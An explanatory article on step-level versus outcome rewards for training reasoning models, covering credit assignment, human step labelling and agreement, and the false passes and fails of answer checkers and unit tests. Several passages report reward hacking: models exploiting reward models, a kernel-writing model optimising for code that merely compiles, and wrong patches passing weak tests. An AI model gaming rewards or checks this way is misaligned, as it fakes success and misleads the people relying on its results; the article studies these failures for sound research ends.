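# Human feedback on reasoning steps and programmatic verification as sources of reward

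## What is a step-level reward, and where can it come from?

A language model writes text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token and appending it. Models tend to answer hard questions better when they first write out some working, called a reasoning trace, and developers now train them to do so at length. A trace is made up of steps. A step can be a line of algebra, a line of code, a move in a formal proof or, for a model that acts as an agent, an action such as running a command. A step-level reward, also called a process reward, is a number given to each step, while an outcome reward is one number for the final result.

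Rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that begins by switching a heater on and off at random. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many rounds it learns the switching pattern that earns 1s. A language model's behaviour is the text it produces. The developer samples several attempts at a problem, called rollouts, assigns each a reward, and adjusts the model so that text like the high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. Training increases only the reward, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the reward comes from.

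Sometimes a few lines of code can produce the reward. If the problem is to add up the primes below 20, a program can compare the model's answer with 77 and return 1 or 0. If the task is to explain opportunity cost, there is no single correct answer to compare against. As Lambert points out, someone has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate, complete and helpful. Training needs more of these judgements than people can comfortably supply, so developers collect some from people and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score work that no one has read.

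### The credit-assignment problem

Suppose Ana buys four pens at £3 each, pays with a £20 note and splits the change equally between her two children. How much does each child get? A model writes:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 pounds.
2. The change is 20 − 12.
3. 20 − 12 = 6.
4. Two children share the change, so divide it by 2.
5. 6 ÷ 2 = 3, so each child gets £3.

The right answer is £4, and the mistake is in step 3. An outcome reward for this solution is 0, which applies to all five lines, including the correct ones. A step-level reward would begin 1, 1, 0. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) explains that for a wrong solution, both kinds of feedback show that a mistake exists, and feedback on steps also shows where it is. For a fully correct solution, the two carry the same information.

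The arithmetic of training shows why the location matters. In the simplest reinforcement-learning rule, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, applies to reasoning models, the change to the model is proportional to

(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π(yₜ | …) is the probability the model gave to token yₜ after reading the problem x and everything it had written so far, and ∇ log π is the direction to adjust the model to make that token more likely. R is the outcome reward, and the baseline b is typically the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. The same number, R − b, multiplies the term for every token in the solution.

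Suppose the model makes four attempts at Ana's problem and two of them reach £4. The average reward is 0.5, so training raises the probability of every token in the two successes with a weight of 0.5 and lowers the probability of every token in the two failures with the same weight. In the failed solution above, that includes steps 1 and 2, which are correct. But if all four attempts begin with those two lines, the increases and decreases cancel for them, while the slip, which occurs only in failures, becomes less likely on balance. Outcome rewards can therefore be used to find an error statistically, over many attempts, whereas a step label would identify the wrong line from a single attempt.

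How well the statistics work depends on the length of the attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing up a final reward, puts a solution to an easy word problem at around 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents' attempts can be longer still, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an attempt fails, a single final reward penalises a wrong command in the third turn as much as the dozens of sound actions after it. Long attempts rarely share their lines, so the cancellation in Ana's case happens only on average and with a lot of noise. *InT* (2026) argues that over hundreds of steps the noise can drown out the signal and stop learning altogether. This does not always happen. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model trained on right-or-wrong rewards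 for mathematics, learned to reason well even though, by Zhang's figures, it averages about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition paper.

Researchers call the task of working out how much each step contributed to the result credit assignment. Credit has a fairly exact meaning, which in simplified form is

credit of a step = P(right answer, given the trace up to and including the step) − P(right answer, given the trace just before it)

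Suppose nine in ten continuations from the end of step 2 reach £4, but only one in ten does from the end of step 3, where the model might still correct the mistake. Step 3 then has a credit of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Steps 4 and 5 barely change the chances, so their credit is close to zero.

Credit is easy to confuse with correctness. If the model had written "20 is an even number" partway through, the line would be true but would earn no credit, because it changes nothing. The literature uses "process reward" for both credit and correctness. *InT* treats a process reward model as an estimate of each step's contribution to success, whereas Lambert describes the usual training labels as marking whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. Comparing two results on step-level rewards therefore requires checking which of these the researchers measured.

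Reward models can cause a similar confusion, because a model can score every step even if nobody judged the steps. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels for final results, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels for steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), both models gave a verdict after every step, and only the labels differed. For Ana's solution, the ORM would have learned from the label "incorrect" at all five steps, since the final answer is wrong. The PRM would have learned from "correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect", because the researchers counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as wrong.

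### What to judge, and who judges it

A developer chooses what to judge (each step or only the result) and, separately, whether a person or a program judges it. Discussions of reasoning models often treat these as a single choice between human grading of steps and automatic checking of answers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, treats the source of a reward and its granularity as separate dimensions.

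The two choices became entangled for a practical reason. A program can easily compare final answers in school mathematics, but in 2022 and 2023 researchers had no dependable program for judging a line of working written in English. Uesato and colleagues gave this as their reason for turning to human annotators, and Lightman and colleagues gave much the same reason a year later. So "steps" came to mean people and "results" came to mean programs. All four combinations exist, though:

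| | A person judges | A program judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Each step** | A grader marks every line of an algebra solution | A proof checker accepts or rejects every move in a formal proof |
| **Only the result** | A reader rates a finished essay | A test suite runs on finished code |

Lightman and colleagues studied the case of the algebra grader. One of their problems describes a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and asks for the numerator. The grader reads the model's solution line by line and marks each line, such as "So 5x = 2(3x − 7)", as positive, negative or neutral. The essay reader instead forms one overall impression, often by comparing two essays and choosing the better one, so the writer doesn't learn which paragraph counted against the essay.

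Lean is a proof checker with its own language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can verify. People usually build a Lean proof out of moves called tactics. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example: from the assumption a = b, prove b = a. Lean starts with a proof state consisting of the assumption and the goal. A single tactic that invokes the symmetry of equality closes the goal, and the kernel, a small trusted core of the software, then verifies the finished proof. Longer proofs pass through many such states. Since Lean processes each tactic in turn, it can judge each one as well as the whole proof, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trained provers on both signals together. Combining them makes sense because a model rewarded only for legal tactics could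 write pages of them without closing the goal and receive no penalty.

A process reward model (PRM) doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. Wu classifies trained models as automated feedback, along with compilers and fixed rules, because they run automatically. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) separates learned reward models, rules or programs, and model judges (language models asked to grade another model's work), which is more useful for deciding how far to trust a reward. A PRM trained on human labels predicts what a grader would have marked, so it belongs indirectly in the "person" column and adds its own errors to the grader's. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly distinguishes a PRM, which predicts whether a step is good, from a programmatic check, which applies a fixed rule to it. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that PRMs can therefore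 be biased or badly calibrated and are open to reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Programs can also fail, since a test suite can pass broken code, but anyone can read the rule a program applies.

### Why running tests normally judges a result

The usual programmatic check for code is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on a known input and compare its output with the expected one. In Lambert's example, the function `fib(n)` should return the nth Fibonacci number. The tests check that `fib(0)` is 0, `fib(1)` is 1 and `fib(10)` is 55, and a function that passes all three earns a reward of 1.

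The three tests are precise, but they don't show where a mistake is. The correct function returns `n` when `n < 2` and otherwise adds the two preceding values. If the model writes `n < 1` instead, `fib(0)` is still 0, but `fib(1)` becomes −1 and `fib(10)` becomes −55. One wrong character makes two tests fail, and neither failure identifies the line that contains it. Some developers set the reward in proportion to the number of tests passed, which would give this function a third of the full reward. This grades the result more finely but still assigns one number to the whole function.

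Tests are also hard to apply to single steps because half a function usually does not run. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) lists code correctness among the qualities one can judge only after seeing the complete output. To get step-level rewards from tests, a developer could divide the program into small functions, each with its own tests, so that every step can be run. If an agent is editing existing software, the developer could run the test suite after every edit and reward the change in the number of passes, although a sound edit may break tests that a later edit repairs. The developer could also estimate the value of a step by sampling many completions of the unfinished solution and counting how many pass the tests. Each of these methods requires assumptions that simply testing the finished program does not.

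### A right answer with a nonsense step

Ana's solution had a wrong step and a wrong answer, so the two kinds of judgement agreed. They can also conflict, because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues describe a problem in which Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The answer is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Their model correctly worked out that Tyrion uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12.

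The outcome reward for this solution is 1, and training on it makes the sentence about two days in a day more probable. A grader reading line by line would reject that sentence because it is false. The sentence did not hurt the final answer, since the model was already likely to reach 12 and did.

The researchers "lemon-picked" this example, meaning they chose it because it was bad. It came from a model they had trained only on whether its final answers were right. But human raters found at least one wrong step in roughly an eighth to a fifth of this model's correct answers, depending on how the researchers selected one solution from 96 samples. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed with one another. Uesato and colleagues report two error rates: final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with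 a wrong step in the working. They care about trace error because it is harder to catch. A school that wanted worked solutions for its pupils could automatically discard every wrong answer and still hand out the solution about Tyrion's masks.

Replacing the program with a person does not by itself solve this problem, because a person who looked only at the final 12 would also pass the solution. Checking each line with a calculator would not help either, since 3 × 2 is 6 and 6 × 2 is 12, and every equation in the trace is true. The error is in the English around the equations, and in 2022 Uesato and colleagues had no program that could reliably find it.

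## How do people grade reasoning steps, and how far do they agree?

Uesato and colleagues paid human annotators to find mistakes like the one about "2 days in a day". An annotator saw a problem from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, the collection's worked solution, and the model's solution. The annotator marked the first step with a major mistake, or reported that there was none. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the model could no longer reach the right solution without undoing it. The second condition covers steps whose arithmetic is correct but whose approach cannot work.

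Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 step labels on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and released them in 2023 as PRM800K. Labellers marked each line positive, negative or neutral. They knew the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but the researchers withheld worked solutions so that labellers would not favour one route to the answer. A worked solution lets a grader spot departures from it quickly, but the grader may then reject a valid method because it looks unfamiliar. Grading without one takes more skill because the grader has to follow the argument unaided.

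Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it is for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading line or a technically valid but poor suggestion. In their summary of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. "20 is an even number" in Ana's problem would be neutral under these instructions. A positive label therefore combines correctness with something close to credit. This mattered little in practice, because counting neutral steps as good rather than bad when scoring solutions changed the results by less than one percentage point.

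### Why labelling stops at the first wrong step

In an early phase, which produced about 5% of PRM800K, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point in a solution and could write their own if all of them were wrong. This was slow, the alternatives were often repetitive, and some solutions went through long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. In the main phase, the model wrote each solution in full beforehand, and labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative.

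Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. First, it makes the comparison with outcome feedback cleaner, because labels beyond that point would have given the step-level method an even larger advantage in information. Second, it keeps the grading work similar for both kinds of feedback. When a problem has no easily checked answer, a grader can only decide whether a solution is correct by looking for its first mistake, so recording its location adds almost no work.

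It also avoids having to decide how to grade later steps that build on an error. After the slip in Ana's solution, the model correctly divides 6 by 2 to get 3, but the 6 is wrong. Uesato and colleagues' labels would count this step as incorrect. The graders for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert-graded solutions to olympiad problems, labelled every step but were given much the same rule. In one example from their instructions, a model writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The second step is also incorrect because it depends on the first. Other graders might well give marks for the method, as schoolteachers often do.

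Stopping at the first mistake loses information when that mistake is minor. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts grade proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and found that models often make small slips before the error that ruins the proof. If a proof has a notation slip in line 2 and relies on a false lemma in line 9, a grader who stops at line 2 never records the false lemma. Kong and colleagues therefore asked their experts to read the whole proof and separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix.

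### Choosing which solutions to label

Labelling time is limited, and many wrong solutions contain mistakes that a reward model already detects. Lightman and colleagues therefore mainly gave their labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best process reward model (PRM) available at the time. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so labelling it is likely to produce useful training data. The researchers collected the main data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds, so that they could select solutions that the latest version scored highly.

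One of their examples contains a convincing mistake. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges, counted five that return the same colour, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him, and returning either one makes the contents match, so the answer is 1/3. The finished PRM failed to catch this error.

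The researchers could not afford to test their selection method with human labellers, so they simulated it. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The wrong-answer solutions it scored highest made up 80% of the training set, and the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions made up the other 20%. Their largest PRM then labelled the solutions in place of people. The researchers estimated that selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labelling solutions at random, based on how quickly performance improved as the number of labelled solutions grew. That estimate comes from small models trained on a larger model's labels, so it may not apply exactly to human labels. When the researchers also retrained the selecting model during the simulation, as they had done in the real project, training became unstable and the results were no better.

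Selection also determined what the PRM could learn from. Only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer, so at most that share could resemble the one about Tyrion's masks, which has a right answer and a bad step. Uesato and colleagues similarly labelled only problems on which their model's most common answer was wrong, although some of the solutions to those problems were right.

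### Turning labels into a reward

A PRM is usually a language model itself. It reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, and outputs a probability r that the step is correct. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual training loss, the number that training pushes down:

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here y is 1 if the human label is "correct" and 0 if it is "incorrect". If a grader marks a step as incorrect, a PRM that gave the step a 0.9 probability of being correct has a loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3, while one that gave it 0.3 has a loss of −log 0.7, or about 0.36. Over many labels, training moves the PRM's probabilities towards the graders' judgments. Lightman and colleagues used the same principle to train their PRM to predict all three of their labels.

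To compare whole solutions, they needed one number for each. They used the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated as a product:

score = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Multiplying makes sense if each r is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are. Labels that stop at the first mistake suit this reading, because the grader has found no mistake in the steps before each labelled one. With multiplication, one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score, as it should be in a proof or a calculation. For example, a four-step solution with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.95 scores about 0.27. Another with 0.95, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95 scores about 0.81, although its first two steps have slightly lower probabilities. Best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, would choose the second.

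The product has a mild bias against long solutions. If every step gets 0.97, a five-step solution scores 0.86 and a twenty-step solution 0.54. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, which would give the first example 0.30. This made little difference. When they selected the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each test problem, the selected solution was correct for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

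Uesato and colleagues instead labeled each step by whether all the steps so far were correct, so the PRM's prediction after the last step already applies to the whole solution and doesn't need to be multiplied by the earlier predictions. They also used the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions. The model proposed 96 candidates for each next step, and the researchers kept the one the PRM scored highest. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions.

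### How often two graders agree

A PRM can only be as consistent as the labels it learns from. Zheng and colleagues call human step labels a high-fidelity signal, but finding people who can supply them takes effort. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the researchers had independently agreed about the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three out of four right, and only 21 passed. The researchers then gave a fifth of the training problems to more than one annotator and dropped everyone who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. This removed four of the 21 annotators and about a fifth of the labelled training data. When the researchers checked the disputed cases by hand, they found that the dropped annotators had usually made mistakes.

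The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. This figure is slightly too high, because the researchers measured it on the same problems they had used to decide whom to drop. They expect the effect to be small, since most annotators were either clearly reliable or clearly unreliable.

Agreement was worse when the researchers evaluated their finished models. Here the annotators read only solutions with a correct final answer, and decided whether the whole trace was sound. They agreed on 87% of solutions. That seems close to 92%, but a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, fell from 0.915 to 0.34. Its formula is

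κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Chance can produce a lot of agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two people each reject one solution in ten without reading any of them, they will still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

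The two published figures are enough to work out the chance rate for the right-answer solutions:

0.34 = (0.87 − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)
0.34 − 0.34pₑ = 0.87 − pₑ
0.66pₑ = 0.53
pₑ ≈ 0.80

Two people would agree on about 80% of solutions by chance, and people who read carefully agreed on only 87%. For the first wrong step, chance agreement is only about 6%, because a solution has many steps and two people guessing would rarely pick the same one.

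If both annotators reject solutions at the same rate, a chance agreement rate of 80% means that each rejects about 11 in 100. With 13 disagreements in 100, both would reject only four or five solutions, exactly one would reject 13, and both would accept the remaining 82 or so. So when one annotator objected to a solution with a right answer, the other usually did not.

When flaws are rare, a few disagreements lower kappa a lot, but the raw results also show poor agreement. For the model that wrote the Tyrion solution, 7.9% of right-answer solutions counted as having a wrong step if both annotators had to object, and 31.7% did if one objection was enough. The choice of rule therefore changes the estimate of how often this model reasoned badly by a factor of four.

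Some of the disagreement was over trivial points. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions that an annotator rejected even though the final answer was correct. They would have accepted one, because the annotator objected only to a blank line before the final answer. Others are clearly bad, such as one about a leaking boat that concludes the boat took on 1.6 litres of water and then gives the correct answer, 16.

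The researchers say the difference arises because a wrong answer often comes from one clear-cut mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. The procedure probably adds to the difference. Annotators had the worked solution in front of them, so when the final answer was wrong, they knew there was a mistake and could keep looking until they found it. They had no such hint when the answer was right. People therefore agree least about flawed solutions with right answers, which is where a human grader would be most useful because an answer check misses these flaws too.

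We can't tell whether PRM800K has the same weakness, because Lightman and colleagues don't report how often labellers agreed with each other. They screened labellers with 30 questions and admitted those who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time, so someone could differ from the researchers a quarter of the time and still be admitted. They also mixed further test questions into the work and removed people whose quality slipped too far.

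### Work at the edge of the grader's expertise

Steps in grade-school arithmetic are about as easy to grade as any. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that judging steps takes more understanding than judging results. Their example was chip design, where anyone can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but only a specialist can say whether a placement decision was good. As models' tasks get harder, fewer people can grade the steps.

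In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians with doctorates or comparable qualifications to grade models' answers to university-level problems, most of which called for proofs. Two of them independently graded the same 180 solutions with access to a reference solution. They agreed on whether a solution was acceptable 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The raw agreement is nearly the same as Uesato's, but the kappa is much higher than Uesato's 0.34 because sound and flawed solutions were more evenly balanced, so the agreement expected by chance was only about 54%.

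Agreement on the location of the error was far lower. When both mathematicians rejected a solution, they chose the same first wrong step only 52.8% of the time, and came within one step of each other 76.9% of the time. These figures are not strictly comparable with the 92% for word problems, which Uesato and colleagues measured after removing unreliable annotators. Still, the difference is large, and step labels are supposed to show where the error is. If one expert marks step 5 as the first wrong step and the other marks step 6, a PRM receives opposite labels for step 5. In nearly a quarter of cases, the marks were further apart and the labels conflicted on more steps.

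Graders can disagree partly because an error in a proof may not have a definite location. A proof that omits the case of negative numbers can consist entirely of true statements. Pandit and colleagues told their graders to mark the last step as wrong if the proof as a whole left out a case. Without this rule, a grader could reasonably mark the step where the cases were first listed. The distinction that Kong and colleagues introduced between fatal and recoverable errors raises a similar problem, since two experts may notice the same gap but disagree about whether it is fatal.

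Research groups usually deal with such disputes by discussion. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently gave 48 olympiad solutions marks out of seven, then settled their disagreements together. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts double-graded more than 40% of the solutions and also talked through the differences. Pandit and colleagues put every solution through three rounds of review after a first grading that alone took 90 minutes on average. Discussion probably makes the labels better, but it seems impractical for hundreds of thousands of steps.

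Length causes disagreement too, even when the task needs no rare knowledge. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of AI agents using computers and phones, some of them 100 steps long, and asked graduate students in computer science whether each agent had done what it was told. Three students judged each of 1,128 recordings. They were unanimous on 75%, and any two agreed 83.3% of the time. Senior reviewers settled the rest and threw out 109 recordings because their quality was too poor. The students judged whole runs, so these figures don't measure how well people would agree on single actions, but they do show that people can struggle to decide whether an agent succeeded even at ordinary office work.

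### Can models help the grader?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. This is plausible because checking a specific objection is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician who might overlook a misused theorem can quickly confirm the problem once a model has pointed it out. Pandit and colleagues already let their graders consult language models, mathematical software and the internet, but only as aids.

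Results from Fang and colleagues suggest that human graders could concentrate on the solutions where a language model's reviews disagree. They had a model review each solution eight times, and the reviews were split on about a quarter of the solutions. When all eight reviews found an error, human experts accepted the solution only 2.8% of the time. When none did, the experts still found a substantive error in 7.5% of cases. However, the model had a reference solution to work from, and nobody has one for a problem that is beyond the available experts.

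Without that help, models miss many errors. Kong and colleagues gave models a problem and a proof and asked whether the proof was valid. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models they tested, rejected about 73% of the invalid proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38%. When the models also had to locate the errors and explain them properly, the best score on invalid proofs dropped to about 56%. Newer models may well do better. But if an assistant overlooks errors, the grader can still check the objections it raises but learns little when it raises none, and may feel falsely reassured.

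Help from models would also be worth less if they made mistakes on the same work as people, and there are some signs that they do. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step checking agent on 21 research-level proofs. The agent verified all but three of the valid proofs, but flawed proofs could mislead it when they presented false, unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. A human grader working outside their own field would be vulnerable to the same thing. Sun and colleagues have more direct evidence. The best of the 27 models they tested judged 89.7% of the agent recordings correctly, but only 69.7% of a harder subset, drawn mostly from recordings on which the human annotators had disagreed. About 70% of the runs in that subset were failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have done about as well.

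## How does a program check code or a mathematical answer, and when is it wrong?

A program gives the same verdict every time it checks the same work, whereas two mathematicians may disagree about where a proof went wrong. But if the program's verdict is wrong, it will repeat the mistake whenever the same case comes up.

Most training on mathematics and code relies on matching final answers or running unit tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the reasoning model of that name, describes both methods. The DeepSeek team preferred them to reward models because they had seen models exploit reward models during large-scale training.

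### Matching a final answer

The developer tells the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, usually a box made with a formatting command. The checker extracts the boxed answer, normalises it by removing spaces, currency signs and so on, and compares the result with the reference answer. If the model boxes "£4.00" for Ana's problem and the reference is "4", the checker has to drop the pound sign and treat 4.00 and 4 as the same number.

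Checkers differ in how many kinds of equality they can detect. The simplest compare two strings. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four checkers, one of which makes up to three comparisons. It checks for identical strings, then for numbers within 0.01% of each other, and finally uses a computer-algebra library, which can show that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1.

### Running code against tests

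A program tests code by running unit tests on it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, where an endless loop or a command that deletes files can do no damage.

To check repairs to existing software, researchers often use tests from the software's own history. SWE-bench, the best-known collection, pairs problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the tests their developers wrote when they fixed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and should continue to do so. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes.

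The alternative to this all-or-nothing reward is the fraction of tests passed, which gave the faulty `fib` a third of the full reward. A fraction can distinguish a nearly finished program from one that barely works, but tests rarely represent equal shares of the work. If ten tests check whether a function recognises prime numbers, and seven of the inputs are not prime, a function that always answers "no" gets a reward of 0.7.

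Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write GPU kernels, short programs that carry out an operation such as multiplying matrices on a graphics processor. At first, incorrect kernels scored 0, even the many that were one syntax fix away from working, and progress stalled after about 50 training steps. When the researchers gave credit for code that merely compiled or ran, the model over-optimised for that and produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. They eventually kept the score of 0 for incorrect kernels, but let the model revise its work over several turns and gave early attempts some of the credit for better ones that followed.

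### From a pass to a learning signal

In the simple training rule described earlier, the weight on an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. DeepSeek-R1's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides by the spread of the rewards. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the weight on attempt i, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

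Suppose one attempt in eight passes. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.3307, so

passing attempt: (1 − 0.125) / 0.3307 ≈ +2.65
each failing attempt: (0 − 0.125) / 0.3307 ≈ −0.38

If four of the eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each failing attempt gets −1. In general, when a share p of the group passes, each passing attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so a success counts for much more when few attempts pass.

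If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. On hard problems, all eight often fail. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, since 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, mentions a training method that discards such groups.

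Dividing by the standard deviation can make training reinforce a partly correct answer as strongly as a correct one. Suppose seven attempts at `fib` pass no tests and the eighth passes one of the three. Its reward is 1/3 instead of the 1 it would get for a full pass, but the standard deviation is also a third as large, so the advantage is still +2.65. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the same attempt would receive an advantage of 0.29, compared with 0.875 for a full pass.

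A wrong attempt that passes the check also receives +2.65 if the other seven fail, so the formula amplifies the check's mistakes as well as its correct judgments.

### Right work that fails

A check can reject correct work, which is a false fail, or accept incorrect work, which is a false pass. Most errors in answer matching are false fails, because the same answer can be written in many ways.

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and tested four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on about half of the cases. The library's default setting would accept an expression but reject it with a full stop added, and spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its failures.

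Models add stray punctuation less often than Xin did, so these percentages are not error rates for training. Gupta and Joshi report that, on models' real answers, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) explains that even careful rules miss some cases, such as a number written as 0.5π or an answer with a unit, like "3 hours". In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the strictest checker rejected a correct answer because of its layout. The reference answer was a list of four number pairs, and the model had put each pair in its own box.

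Answer matching seldom passes wrong answers, but Xin found that the checker with the 0.01% tolerance accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. Miscounting by one is a common mistake in counting problems.

A language model can recognise equivalent answers more flexibly than fixed rules, but it tends to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 competition problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. One compromise is to consult a small model only when the rules reject an answer. In one study this improved the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points, but the researchers did not report how many wrong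 answers the small model accepted.

In code, false fails often come from tests that require something the task never mentioned. In one SWE-bench task, a model must make a diagram-drawing tool use type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' own fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A solution that gives the function a different name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another task, the description covers only one of three faults that the developers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

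OpenAI looked for such flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had already screened in 2024. It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the task description left out. The rate across all 500 tasks is probably lower, since OpenAI audited only those the model struggled with, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks it found already make up 16% of the full set.

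OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, mostly because their tests are too strict or cover too little, or because their descriptions are vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

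Training on a task whose tests reject every valid solution mostly wastes computing time, because all the attempts fail and all the advantages are zero. Training does more harm if a few attempts pass for the wrong reason. OpenAI describes a task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning trace shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Rewarding that attempt would reinforce memory of the project's history at least as much as skill in repairing code.

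### Wrong code that passes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one program must pass a database password to another as text. The correct fix converts the password to text first, in case it was supplied as a number. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches (sets of code changes) passed without the conversion.

The researchers strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, produced by 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%). Of 100 rejected patches they examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but failed to handle others.

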